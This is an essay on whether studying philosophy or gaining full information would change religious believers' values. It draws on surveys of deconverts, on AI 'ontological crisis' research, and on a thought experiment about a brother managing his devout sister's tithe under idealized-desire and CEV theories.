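Philosophers of religion answered very differently from philosophers as a whole. Among the 47 who took part in the 2009 survey, 72% favoured theism and 19% atheism. So if a believer tries to predict what she would think after learning more philosophy, her answer depends on whether she goes by the majority of all philosophers, who favoured atheism, or the majority of those who know the arguments about God best, who favoured theism.

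Neither majority shows how studying philosophy affects belief, because people choose what to study. Suppose a university has 200 theists and 800 non-theists studying philosophy. If 10% of the theists and 1% of the non-theists choose to specialize in religion, the specialists will include 20 theists and 8 non-theists. Theists will then make up 71% of the specialists, almost exactly the share in the survey, although nobody has changed their mind. Theists could remain the majority even if studying religion weakened some specialists' faith.

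Selection may also explain the atheist majority among philosophers in general, since people who already doubt what others tell them may be drawn to a subject that rewards doubt. There is evidence of such selection in science. Elaine Howard Ecklund and Christopher Scheitle surveyed scientists at 21 leading American universities and reported in 2007 that many had grown up in homes where religion mattered little. The scientists' upbringing predicted their religiosity better than their field did, which suggests that learning physics or biology was not the main reason for their unbelief.

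Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt asked several hundred philosophers to rate well-known arguments for and against God's existence, such as the argument that the universe must have a cause and the argument that a good God would not allow so much suffering. Theists rated the arguments for God as stronger, and those against as weaker, than atheists did. Philosophers may have adopted their views because they found certain arguments strong, or they may find arguments strong because those arguments support what they already believe. A single survey can't show which is true, but if training alone determined how strong philosophers find an argument, those with the same training should agree more than they do.

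In a 2018 study, De Cruz asked more than a hundred philosophers of religion how they had come to the subject and whether it had changed their beliefs. Many had been religious before they began and took it up to understand their faith better. Of those who changed sides, more had moved from theism to atheism or agnosticism than in the other direction. Others kept their faith but held it less rigidly, or came to see more merit in the opposing view. De Cruz concluded that upbringing and education influence the positions that philosophers of religion take.

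Her findings support selection as the main reason most of these specialists are theists. If studying the arguments usually led people to God, conversions should have outnumbered losses of faith. Instead, losses outnumbered conversions, which is some evidence that study weakens belief. But if most of these specialists started with a faith, as most Americans do, losses could outnumber conversions even if the arguments were equally persuasive in both directions.

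De Cruz's study also included only people who were still in the field. In 2010 the atheist philosopher Keith Parsons announced that he would stop working on the philosophy of religion because he no longer found the case for theism worth serious attention. Each departure like his raises the share of theists among those who remain. A believer who lost her faith and moved to another subject would also be missing from the study. Predicting how ten years of studying the arguments would affect a believer requires data on people who began as believers, including those who left the field. Most of those who stayed seem to have kept their belief in God, but nobody has counted those who left.

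## What happens to values when belief goes

A woman who stops believing in God may still give away a tenth of her income, feel uneasy about gambling and occasionally worry about hell. Psychologists use the term "religious residue" for the habits, feelings and values that persist after a person stops identifying as religious.

### Between the religious and the never religious

*People who have lost their religion show "residues" of religious past* (Young, 2020) describes studies in which Daryl Van Tongeren and his colleagues compared religious, formerly religious and never religious people to see whether traces of religion remain after people leave it. The first surveyed 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, about 21% of whom were formerly religious. It asked, for example, how helpful respondents considered themselves, and whether they wanted everyone in a group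 to do well or mainly themselves. In all three places, the religious gave the most generous answers and the never religious the least generous, with the formerly religious in between.

In the second study, 1,626 people could donate part of their payment to Save the Children and volunteer to answer extra questions for up to 15 minutes. The religious donated most, the formerly religious less and the never religious least. The currently religious also volunteered more time than the other two groups, which did not clearly differ. Young objects that the researchers had asked about religion first, which may have prompted people with a religious past to act generously. Van Tongeren thinks this unlikely because the participants answered so many other questions, but the question order leaves some doubt.

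Later studies found a similar pattern in people's moral views. *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) covers five "moral foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority, and purity, which includes disapproval of things people find disgusting. In samples of 312 and 957 people, the formerly religious again came between the other two groups. The exception was fairness, which religious and formerly religious people supported about equally, according to *Faith still shapes morals and values*, an article in The Conversation by some of the same researchers.

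Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues (2021), in *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans*, used a survey that followed American teenagers into their mid-to-late twenties and measured ten basic values listed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. On security, conformity and tradition, those who had left a religion fell between the religious and the never religious, and former evangelicals stayed closest to the religious. But Gayman (2021) reports in *‘Residue effect’* that leavers also cared more about independence, pleasure and achievement than people who had never been religious, which the lingering influence of their former religion can't explain. The researchers suggest that leavers may enjoy freedoms their religion had restricted, though they haven't tested this.

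None of these comparisons shows that religion made people generous or traditional. Parents who take their children to church may also be unusually generous, and their children might have turned out the same without church.

A second problem is that these studies mostly classify people by whether they identify with a religion, so the formerly religious include many who still believe in God. Their values may resemble those of churchgoers because they still share churchgoers' beliefs, rather than because religious values outlast belief. *New research shows God-believing ‘nones’ align closely with religious Americans* (Gayman, 2026) describes a study in which religiously unaffiliated people who believed in God were far more likely than other unaffiliated people to share the policy preferences of religious people.

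### Does residue fade?

The third study in *Religious Identity and Morality* followed 2,071 adolescents and young adults through four rounds of interviews. The longer ago people had left religion, the more their moral views resembled those of people who had never been religious. The researchers suggest that religion's influence on moral views gradually fades after people leave.

The same pattern could also appear if residue never faded and simply depended on how long people had been religious. Everyone in the study was about the same age, so people who had been out of religion longer had also spent less time in it. A 25-year-old who left at 15 has had eight more years to lose her religious values than one who left at 23, but she also had eight fewer years to absorb them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to repeatedly measure people who left at the same age.

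*Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion* (Chen and Streib, 2026) covers 4,451 people, including 502 interviewed more than once, with measurements on average eight years before and eight years after people reported a deconversion. It found some signs of religious residue, but a longer movement towards finding religion irrelevant seemed to override them. Deconverts were already less religious than others at the first measurement. However, this result is mainly about religious beliefs and feelings, and people could lose all interest in God and still be as generous as before.

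### Which values depend on doctrine

Ramsay (2010) takes a philosophical approach in *A Man Loses His Faith*. Peter, a good man near the end of his life, reads a scientist's book and becomes convinced that there is no God. Ramsay asks which moral beliefs Peter should now give up.

Ramsay describes four answers that Christians might give. The first is that reason can discover every moral principle without revelation, so Peter has no need to change anything. The second is that faith may have changed how he understood those principles. He might keep the principle of charity, for example, but count fewer people as his neighbours. Ramsay thinks Thomas Aquinas would have come closest to this answer. The third is that Christianity adds truths that reason could never have found, such as the blessings Jesus promised to the meek, and that Peter can now ignore these while keeping ordinary morality.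 The fourth is that morality is simply what God wills, in which case Peter's has lost its foundation, and he will keep only what he is attached to or has found a new justification for.

These answers concern what it would make sense for Peter to give up, and people don't always do what makes sense. But they suggest sorting values by how closely they depend on doctrine. Some rules rest on God's command, and a person who no longer believes in God has lost the reason to follow them. The case study *Hijab No More* describes a woman who gave up the hijab after losing her faith in Islam. Religion supports other values, such as kindness to friends and relatives, without being their only basis. A third group of values is about equally common among believers and unbelievers.

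*Personality and values of deconverts* (Saroglou, Karim and Day, 2020) measured all ten of Schwartz's values among adults in Belgium. Unlike most research on residue, it classified people by whether they believed in God. The table compares 126 believers who were raised religious, 123 people who were raised religious but no longer believed, and 123 unbelievers who were not raised religious. The scores are averages on a six-point scale.

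| Value | Tie to doctrine | Believers | Deconverts | Never religious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Rests partly on religious rules | 3.66 | 2.36 | 2.25 |
| Benevolence (care for people one is close to) | Religion supports it | 5.31 | 5.23 | 5.12 |
| Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) | Common in every group | 5.11 | 5.11 | 5.16 |

On tradition, the deconverts had moved about 92% of the way from the believers' average to that of the never religious:

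(3.66 − 2.36) ÷ (3.66 − 2.25) = 1.30 ÷ 1.41 = 0.92.

Of the values on the questionnaire, tradition is the closest to obeying a divine command, but it isn't the same thing. One of the two questions about tradition is whether people follow customs handed down by their religion or family, so unbelievers would almost inevitably score lower.

Benevolence differed much less between the groups. The deconverts' average was between the other two and not clearly different from either. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, a religious upbringing predicted benevolence, but present belief in God did not. One would expect this if religious families teach kindness and their children still value it after they stop believing. The effect was small, though, and the same families might have taught kindness without religion.

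Universalism was similarly high in all three groups. This suggests that unbelievers as a group had about as much concern for strangers as believers did, but it doesn't rule out that some people's concern depended on God.

The sample is a weak basis for generalizing about Belgians or anyone else. Participants were recruited through one researcher's acquaintances and the people those acquaintances knew, and 79% were women. The believers were 40 years old on average, the deconverts 32 and the never religious 25. Deconverts seemed to care less about power than the never religious did, but this was partly because the deconverts were older.

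The Belgian deconverts had almost entirely given up tradition, while young Americans who left a religion still valued tradition more than those who never had a religion. The way the studies classified people may explain some of this difference, because Americans who left a church but still believe in God still have a reason to follow some of its rules. Belgium is also more secular, so people there may face less social pressure to keep old customs.

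### Following people as they leave

Surveying people before and after they leave a religion gives better evidence of what leaving changes. In *Psychological changes during faith exit*, Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018) had 632 Chinese Protestants complete the same questionnaires six times over three years. In that time, 188 stopped calling themselves Protestants. According to Jarrett's *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?* (2018), about 82% of those who left became non-believers, while the rest adopted another religion or called themselves "other".

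Leavers' personalities and most of their values changed no differently from those of people who stayed. One value, stimulation (the wish for novelty and excitement), increased more among leavers. They also came to believe more strongly that fate governs life but that people can influence it, which is odd if people replace God with a scientific worldview. With so many measures, one or two differences could be due to chance, but large changes in values after leaving would probably have been visible.

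Values changed more among people who joined a religion than among those who left one. *In search of the psychological antecedents and consequences of Christian conversion* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues, 2017), a companion study, found that several of the converts' personal values had changed by the end of the study, though their personalities had not. This may be because converts join a group that teaches particular values, while people who leave may not join another group.

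About half of the people who left their religion became less anxious and depressed relative to those who stayed, and about half became more so. The leavers' symptoms also varied much more over time than the stayers' did, which suggests that leaving helped some people and harmed others. The even split alone would not show this, since about half of any group does better than average. Leavers who started out with a poor quality of life were more likely to get worse.

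The New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study follows a much larger national sample, and Van Tongeren's team used its data on 31,604 people from 2009 to 2017. Religious people were about twice as likely to volunteer as non-religious people. In any year, volunteers who gave up their religion were much more likely to continue volunteering than to stop. The researchers count this as residue, but Young points out that volunteering may be part of a person's identity whether or not she is religious. Suppose 80% of volunteers who leave a religion are still volunteering a year later, and so are 80% of volunteers who never had one. The leavers would then simply have kept a habit, as volunteers usually do. Even so, the finding counts against the idea that people stop helping others when they no longer have a religious reason to.

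Political views follow a different pattern. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) combines eight samples totaling 11,017 people from three countries. The formerly religious were more liberal than the religious in both the surveys of adults and the studies that followed young people over time. In the studies of young people, the formerly religious held about the same views as the never religious, however long ago they had left. In the pooled adult surveys, they were slightly more liberal than the never religious.

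Petrova (2026), in *Former Christians express more progressive political views than lifelong nonbelievers*, reports that in another American study, this gap was closely related to how threatening former Christians found conservative Christian groups. If that sense of threat explains the gap, their politics are partly a reaction to the religion they left, and they might hold different views if they had grown up in a church with different politics.

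### When values change first

*Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion* (Petrova, 2025) describes a long-term study of 1,857 adolescents and young adults that tested whether religion or politics changed first. People who left a religion tended to become more liberal afterwards, but becoming more liberal didn't significantly predict leaving. Earlier American research on adults found that politics influenced religion. Both findings could be right, because a 16-year-old may drop her parents' religion before she has settled political views, while a 40-year-old who already votes against her church's allies may start to feel unwelcome there. The newer study measured politics with one broad question, so it could have missed earlier changes of mind on specific issues such as gay marriage.

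For more general values, there is good evidence that leavers and stayers differ before the leavers go. At the start of Hui's study, people who later left placed less weight on tradition, conformity and benevolence than those who stayed, and more on self-direction, pleasure and power. Hui and colleagues note that the future leavers' values and beliefs already resembled those of non-believers in other research. Researchers who surveyed the leavers only afterward might have concluded that losing faith had made them less traditional.

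This doesn't prove that values changed before doubt began. A student who has privately doubted for years may already care less about tradition and still call herself a Protestant. Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2024) found that outward and inward changes didn't happen together among converts either. Dutch people who were about to become Christians went to services and prayed more often, but their belief in God had not increased.

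Landon Schnabel and three colleagues followed 1,348 Americans born in the late 1980s from adolescence into early adulthood, according to The Christian Post's *Americans are swapping organized religion for personal truth*. Dolan (2025), in *Millennials are abandoning organized religion. A new study provides insight into why*, reports that their involvement in organized religion fell sharply over ten years, but many kept some form of spirituality and reshaped it. In *America isn’t becoming less spiritual — it’s becoming differently spiritual* (2025), Schnabel writes that churches that insist on rigid doctrine and conservative politics risk driving out people who value authenticity and inclusion.

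Schnabel adds that most people who felt this tension have already left, which would explain why the share of Americans without a religion has recently stopped rising. That is plausible, but other explanations fit too. Many of these young people kept some spiritual beliefs, so the study is better evidence that a conflict of values can lead people to leave a church than that it can end their belief in God.

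Researchers call such a conflict value misalignment, and it can weaken people's loyalty without driving them out. *When Ingroups Aren't "In"* reports that liberal Christians showed less favouritism towards their own religious group because its views were more conservative than theirs. In *The Deconversion as Conflict Hypothesis* (2025), Oakley Hill uses a case study of current and former Latter-day Saints to argue that misalignment leads to a growing conflict between a member and the institution, until leaving seems less bad than staying unhappily. Hill also criticizes existing versions of the theory for conceiving of values too thinly. Two members may both value honesty, for example, but disagree about whether it requires a church to publish the embarrassing parts of its history.

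Misalignment can't fully explain deconversion, since many members disagree with their church and stay. But when a person's values changed first, that change may have contributed to her loss of faith.

### Valuing something that turns out not to exist

A believer whose main goal was to please God, and who then concludes there is no God, is in the same position as Fred when neither box holds a diamond. AI researchers have studied a similar problem in artificial agents.

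*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent's ontology changes and its goal may no longer be well defined. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains, and programmers may define its goal in terms of those contents. For example, they might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by how atoms move. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer have a definite meaning.

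De Blanc's proposed solution is to match each state in the new model with states in the old one. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five. A computer program looks for the matching under which the two models agree as closely as possible about what the agent will see and what its movements will do. The agent can then calculate

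value of a new state = sum of (probability of matching each old state × value of that old state).

The middle position of the five matches the second and third of the old four, each with a probability of about one half. Both were worth 0, so the middle position is worth 0 too. The new right-hand end matches the old one with near certainty, so it is worth 1, and the agent goes there.

This works because the corridor still has a right-hand end. We can also apply the method to a simplified believer. In her old model, either she prays and God is pleased, which is worth 1, or she doesn't pray and God is displeased, which is worth 0. In her new model, there is no God, and she either prays or doesn't. If she expects each choice to look and feel the same in both models, the method matches praying with praying and gives it a value of 1. By this method, she should keep praying even though she thinks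 nobody is listening.

Most former believers don't seem to solve the problem that way. Saroglou and colleagues scored people on a seven-point scale that combined how often they prayed with how important God and religion were to them. Believers averaged 4.99, deconverts 1.57 and the never religious 1.32. These results are not a strong objection to de Blanc's method, which he calls ad hoc and limits to simple models. He also suggests that researchers find out how people reinterpret their values when their own models change.

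*Ontological crisis*, an entry on the rationality and AI website LessWrong, describes loss of faith in God as a clear example of a human ontological crisis. According to the entry, a believer's goals may suddenly become obsolete or even nonsensical, and the believer must go through a deep crisis and rebuild them.

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) thinks losing faith is at most a very mild ontological crisis. He illustrates such a crisis with a robot that collects spare change around a house until a prankster replaces its everyday model of the world with particle physics. Because its goal refers to coins and the new model contains only particles, the robot crashes. A believer who loses her faith no longer has gods in her model of the world, but it still contains herself, other people and ordinary objects, so most of what she cares about is still there.

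Some readers replied that this underestimates the problem. They argued that the robot only has to translate its idea of a coin, since a coin made of particles is still a coin, but a God who doesn't exist has no counterpart to translate into. Another reader considered a believer who ranks avoiding God's displeasure above everything else. While she believes, her other preferences matter only when God is indifferent between her options, but once she stops believing, they decide everything. She may not need new values, but she has had little practice weighing her old ones against each other.

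Each side is right about some values. A person can be kind to her sister without believing in God, and the Belgian deconverts valued benevolence nearly as much as believers did. But keeping the Sabbath to honour God depends on that belief, and a person who had built her life around such duties would have much more to replace if she lost it.

Former believers' accounts fit neither description exactly. In *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents*, young people recalled emotional turmoil, then mourning for their lost beliefs, and later adaptation. One said that the thought of going to hell for leaving the church "stuck with me and was terrifying". Someone who still fears hell hasn't fully adopted a model of the world without God, though the experience does sound like a crisis. *To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024) examines such lingering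 negative beliefs among people who have left religion. In the theory, an agent replaces one model with another and then repairs its goals, but these young people seem to have held parts of both models at once.

Hui's results also make it unlikely that everyone who leaves goes through a deep crisis, since about half of the leavers felt better. Many had probably begun to care about other things years earlier. *Value Transitions During Religious Disaffiliation from the Latter-day Saints Faith*, a study of 24 young adults who had left the church, describes how they moved from values the church had taught them to values they had identified for themselves. Unlike the robot, they could gradually work out what mattered to them, and in the meantime they still had friends, jobs and families to care about.

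## Would full information change what believers value? The argument step by step

Suppose Hannah, a devout Christian, gives a tenth of her $60,000 annual income to her church as a tithe. After a stroke she can no longer manage her money, and her brother Tom takes over. Tom is an atheist, but he wants to spend the money as Hannah would want. He stops the tithe because he thinks she wouldn't pay it if she knew all the facts.

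Tom is relying on four premises:

1. Some of Hannah's values depend on religious beliefs about matters of fact, such as that God exists and commands tithing.
2. Full information would change those beliefs.
3. If the beliefs changed, she would lose the values that depend on them.
4. Tom can predict what she would value then.

The first three premises would show only that Hannah would no longer tithe for her present religious reasons. Tom also needs the fourth to know what to do with the $6,000. Anyone predicting the result of CEV for a religious population would need all four too.

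### What Hannah's tithe rests on

People often tithe for several reasons at once, and some of these have little to do with God.

| Why Hannah tithes | Belief behind it | What remains if the belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| God commands it | God exists and requires a tenth | No reason to give exactly a tenth |
| God rewards people who give | God exists and keeps this promise | A cost of $6,000 with no reward |
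| She is grateful for her life | God gave it to her | Gratitude, with nobody to thank |
| The church runs a food bank | The money feeds people | A reason to support a different food bank |
| Her parents always tithed | None about God | The same reason as before |

The first premise is clearly true of the first two reasons. Her beliefs about God also explain why she gives a tenth and why she gives it to the church, but they may have much less to do with why she gives money away at all.

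Before the stroke, Tom could have asked Hannah what she would do if there were no God, but her answer might have misled him. Some believers say they would see no reason to be good without God, yet volunteers who leave a religion mostly keep volunteering. Hannah may also believe in a generous God partly because she already admired generosity. In that case, she could still value generosity without the belief.

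Other relevant facts concern only the church. James Huntsman, a former Latter-day Saint, sued the church for about $5 million in tithes, claiming that it had misled him about whether tithing money paid for a shopping mall in Salt Lake City. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2025. A tither who disliked how her church spent its money might give to another church without doubting God. Tom could look into church spending without settling any theological questions.

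### Stipulating the facts

The second premise has a problem whether Tom means full information or a reflection procedure. If he stipulates that the informed Hannah knows every relevant fact, she gives up her belief in God only if it is false, so surveys of people who have left religion are irrelevant. If Tom is 95% sure that there is no God, he should be about 95% sure that a fully informed Hannah would agree with him, and if Hannah is 99% sure that there is a God, she should be about as sure that she would still believe.

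If Hannah's faith is true, full information would confirm it, and she might give more than a tenth. Tom's values would change instead. If Hannah were healthy and managing Tom's money, she could use the same four premises and her own view of the facts to justify sending a tenth of his salary to her church.

Disagreement about Jesus bears on the second premise. Christians traditionally believe that he was the Son of God and died on the cross. Muslims deny that he was God's son, and most also deny that he died that way. By Pew Research Center's count, about 29% of the world's people were Christian in 2020 and 26% were Muslim. The two groups can't both be right about Jesus, so full information would change an important religious belief for a great many people, whatever the truth is.

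This doesn't show that they would become atheists. If Hannah learned that Islam was true, she would have a duty to give zakat, usually 2.5% of a person's savings and certain other wealth each year, mainly for people in need. On savings of $40,000, she would owe $1,000 instead of $6,000. She would have changed her religion but would still give money away because God commanded it.

Yudkowsky relies on stipulated facts in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post that compares CEV with theories like Railton's. In his example, someone is about to drink bleach, thinking it is water. An AI that only predicted his choices would expect him to drink it. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI separate what the person ultimately wants from what he believes, replace his beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and rerun its model of him. The modeled person then chooses water.

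In Hannah's case, the result would depend on what the AI believed about God, so the method would be only as reliable as the AI on that subject. It would also be hard to separate her beliefs from her values. "Do what God commands" looks like a value, and she could keep it even if all her beliefs were replaced. But if she no longer believed in God, it would give her no guidance about the $6,000.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

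Tom may instead mean that Hannah would change her mind if she went through some reflection procedure, in which case evidence about real people does matter.

Richard Brandt's test comes closest to a procedure that someone could carry out. A desire passes if it survives when the person confronts the relevant information repeatedly, vividly and at an appropriate time. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and drew on research into therapies that change people's behaviour partly by confronting them with facts. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt excludes much of ordinary therapy. Nobody may use prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments to influence the person, or relaxation techniques to change her mood, because Brandt wanted only facts and logic to affect her desires.

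For Hannah, this might mean that whenever she was about to write the cheque, she thought about what the church did with last year's money, what else $6,000 could buy, and how she came to want to tithe. Brandt described four common kinds of mistaken desire. Some rest on false beliefs, some are artificially instilled by a culture, some generalize from untypical examples, and some are exaggerated because of early deprivation. If Hannah's parents praised her whenever she put a dime from each dollar of her pocket money in the collection plate, Tom could argue that her culture artificially instilled her desire to tithe.

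Brandt counts only information available in the person's own time, roughly the science of the day and whatever else public evidence supports. Hannah would learn what biblical scholars have found, but she would learn whether God exists only if public evidence could settle it. She could therefore complete the procedure and still be wrong about God.

Brandt also accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that no amount of vivid information removes them, and that these desires are rational by his definition. Sennett objects that an alcoholic's craving would then count as rational if it survived the loss of his family and job. He suggests that three categories may be more natural. Desires that the therapy weakens would be irrational, those it creates or strengthens would be rational, and those it leaves alone would be neither.

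This is a serious problem for Tom, because the more thoroughly Hannah's parents trained her to tithe, the more likely it is that her desire will pass Brandt's test. The philosopher Adrian Piper makes a related criticism in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*. Piper thinks Brandt has described a way of undoing childhood conditioning, which can separate psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones but can't show which desires are rational.

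Nobody seems to have put believers through Brandt's procedure, so Tom has to rely on studies of schooling and of training in careful thinking. These found at most modest and uneven changes in religious belief, so his best guess should be that a course of this sort would not change what Hannah believes.

### When exposure is brief, biased and costly

Tom could reply that none of these studies came close to meeting Brandt's conditions. The experiments on argument were brief too, and few of them were about whether God exists. Outside experiments, believers often hear the case against their faith from people they distrust, and they know they could lose their friends if they accepted it. A believer who has only glanced at the arguments may have kept her faith because she didn't examine them closely.

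This is a reasonable defence, but it also applies to people who left. Many of them learned about their church's history from a website with a strong point of view, or when they were already angry with its leaders. If poor conditions make Hannah's continued belief weak evidence of what she would believe after full reflection, Tom must also treat a former believer's departure as equally weak evidence of what he would believe.

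A change of mind is better evidence that an argument impressed someone when everything else in her life pushed the other way. A Hasidic father who stops believing even though he may lose his children probably hasn't done so for convenience. The same is true of a woman who becomes a Christian and loses the respect of her atheist family. Where almost everyone has left religion, staying may be the harder choice, so someone who stays after years of study is also informative. Tom would have to look at people who resisted pressure in both directions, and he would still learn only how strong the arguments had seemed to them.

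He also needs to say in advance how much exposure would be enough. If he decides that every believer who still believes after studying the arguments needs to study longer, "enough exposure" will mean whatever produces unbelief, and no evidence could count against the second premise.

### Faith that sets evidence aside

Some believers could complete Brandt's procedure, fail to answer the arguments against God, and think they didn't need to answer them. Marsh (2017), in *On the Socratic Injunction to Follow the Argument Where It Leads*, compares this attitude to that of the philosopher G. E. Moore, who was surer of common sense than of any argument against it. A student who can't refute Zeno's argument that motion is impossible will still believe that things move and will assume that the argument contains a mistake.

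Alvin Plantinga defends a similar view about God. Suppose witnesses and DNA evidence all indicate that you committed a murder this morning, but you clearly remember hiking in the woods all morning. You could reasonably keep believing you are innocent even if you couldn't explain the evidence. Plantinga thinks a believer's experience of God may outweigh objections in the same way. William Rowe, an atheist, even recommended this kind of reply to his own argument that the suffering in the world counts against God. A theist could start from her confidence that God exists and conclude that one of Rowe's premises must be false. William Lane Craig goes further, holding that the experience of the Holy Spirit overwhelms all contrary evidence for someone who attends to it fully.

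Marsh argues that these views are less plausible than Moore's defence of common sense, and that philosophers of religion shouldn't rely on them until someone defends them better. He doesn't claim to have refuted them. His advice applies to secular critics too. One of his examples is Huw Price, who reviewed a book by John Leslie but declined to engage with Leslie's theological arguments because doing so would have seemed "a kind of moral defeat".

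If Hannah thinks as Plantinga does, Brandt's procedure may not affect her faith, and her desire to obey God may pass his test. But her attitude makes no difference if Tom stipulates the facts. A fully informed Hannah would know whether what she felt in prayer came from God, just as a fully informed murder suspect would know whether he was in the woods.

Hannah may also value faith in itself. On Lara Buchak's account, a person with faith in God is willing to stop looking for further evidence about whether God exists. A fully informed person can't have this kind of faith, because she has no further evidence to forgo. So even if God existed and the informed Hannah became more devout in every other way, she would have to give up something the actual Hannah cares about.

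*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives an example of the same difficulty. A woman who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and so doesn't want to look it up. Philosophers such as Railton therefore ask what the informed person would advise the actual person to want. An informed Hannah who did not want faith for herself might still want the actual Hannah to have it.

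### Could anyone be fully informed?

Several philosophers doubt that there is a definite answer to what a person would want if she knew everything relevant. Their objections would apply even if everyone agreed about God.

J. David Velleman objected in 1988 to Brandt's requirement that people represent the facts in an ideally vivid way. The same facts can be presented vividly in many ways, which can affect a person's desires differently. Hannah could see the results of her tithe in a chart or in a film about one family that used the food bank. Both could be accurate, but the film might make her much keener to give. Brandt could have her see both, but the order might matter. He could also count only the desires she would have under every fair presentation, but this might leave many of her wishes undecided.

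Don Loeb argued in 1995 that learning enough to be fully informed would take a person several lifetimes. According to *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post that summarizes the debate, he also thought the information shouldn't be limited to the science of the person's own day, because what is good for someone would then depend too much on when she lived. Two tithers with the same character, one alive in 1300 and the other today, could have different interests just because scientists had learned more in between. The post replies that the limits of human learning don't apply to a sufficiently powerful mind. This is true, but the more powerful the mind is, the less obvious it is that its wishes are Hannah's.

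Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable, because a person can judge some lives only by living them, and living one can leave her unable to experience another without bias. An informed Hannah would need to know what it is like to pray with complete trust, and what it is like never to have believed in God. If she lived these lives one after the other, the first would affect her experience of the second.

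She could avoid this by forgetting each life before she began the next and recovering all the memories at the end. But remembering a prayer alongside sixty years of contented atheism may be nothing like praying. Sobel adds that the process might drive her mad. Former believers are in a similar position on a small scale, because they have lived with and without faith but now remember their religious life without holding its beliefs.

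Sobel's critics have answered in several ways. Anton Tupa argues that a person doesn't have to share the point of view of someone living a life to assess it, because she may be able to learn enough from an accurate description. Mark Murphy suggests that a theory that requires less information might escape the objection. Yudkowsky points out that living a life can make someone a worse judge of it. If he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him heroin.

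Sobel also objects that an informed Hannah at 30 might disagree with an informed Hannah at 60, with no principled way to choose between them. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* considers a kind of parliament in which many versions of a person, with different histories, vote and bargain. No member would have to live every life, but each would know only some of them, and someone would have to choose the members. A parliament of seven Hannahs who had kept their faith and three who had lost it would probably vote to go on tithing, but it might vote to stop if the numbers were reversed.

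Sobel also worried that a perfected person might find her actual self so limited that she would think that self better off dead. Yudkowsky suggests that this judgment comes from the human tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains, which an AI should correct before asking the perfected person for advice. An informed Hannah who had lost her faith could make a similar mistake, judging her earlier life by how painful it would be to return to it and missing how good it had been.

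Connie Rosati asked why a person should listen to her informed self. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati holds that something is good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about. Suppose information turned Hannah into a woman who thought gratitude was childish. The actual Hannah wouldn't want to become that woman and might see no reason to take her advice. Rosati also doubted that one person could take in everything, because people's characters limit which lives they can appreciate. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals about whom to become are part of what motivates her. If so, the informed Hannah would begin from the actual Hannah's ideals, though she might not keep them all.

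Tom could avoid many of these problems by asking for much less than full information. He could ask what Hannah would want if she learned only that there is no God and otherwise changed as little as possible. This question is clearer, but it assumes the second premise.

### What would happen to the $6,000

Even if Tom is right about God, Hannah could lose a reason for tithing without losing the desire to tithe. She would surely stop expecting God to reward her. But desires can outlast the beliefs that produced them, a phenomenon the psychologist Gordon Allport called functional autonomy. In one of his examples, a former sailor still longs for the sea, although he first went there only to earn a living.

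An idealizing subjectivist might reply that Hannah would lose the leftover desire too if she thought about it long enough. Perhaps she would, or perhaps she would decide that she liked the custom and keep it, as many atheists keep Christmas. And if her other reasons, the food bank and her parents' example, were enough on their own to make her give, losing her belief in God's command might change very little. The third premise is therefore most likely to hold for values with a single, clearly religious basis.

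The fourth premise is the weakest. Without her faith, Hannah might give the $6,000 to a secular food bank, spend it on her grandchildren, or give $1,000 to the church out of loyalty and save the rest. Tom can't tell from research on former believers which she would choose, because it reports only how groups behave on average. Sobel, who later defended idealizing people's desires, mentions a common complaint that nobody could know much about what a highly idealized person would want.

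Tom's best evidence is what he knows about Hannah herself. If she also gave to secular charities, she probably cares about the people they help, and he could send the money there. If she often complained about what the church spent on its building, she might have wanted to change where the money went even while she believed. If she gave no more than the tenth she thought God required, he has much less evidence.

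He would also have to remember that the informed Hannah is advising the actual Hannah, who still believes the prophet Malachi's claim in the Bible that people who withhold their tithes are robbing God. If the actual Hannah recovered, she would find that her brother had been withholding the tithe in her name. The informed Hannah would know how much that would upset her, so she might ask Tom to go on paying it, even if she was certain that there was no God.

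## Would reflection bring people together, and would its result have authority?

Tom has to predict what one sister would want. An AI that followed CEV would have to do this for everyone, and would act only where the results agreed. Yudkowsky came close to discussing the problem of religion in 2004, when he answered a question people sometimes asked him: what if al-Qaeda programmers write an AI?

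He expects careless al-Qaeda programmers to fail as any careless programmers would, in their case by filling the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. So he imagines unusually careful ones, who keep al-Qaeda's morals but fear that their own mistakes could ruin the future of Islam. To find a safeguard, they ask what they would advise an atheist American Jew who was building such a machine. He wouldn't follow the Qur'an if they told him to, and would accept only advice that he could equally well give to them. They would therefore tell him not to trust his present self, and to work out what he would want if he knew more and had grown up farther together with humanity. They would also tell him to include the whole world, since they couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims.

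Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so the programmers would want the AI to extrapolate far enough for everyone to see "the light of Islam". Yudkowsky seems to expect a different result. When he discusses whether anyone should look at the predicted outcome before the AI acts on it, he says he wouldn't want these programmers to discover that "we'll all end up as atheists". He makes this remark in passing and doesn't argue for it.

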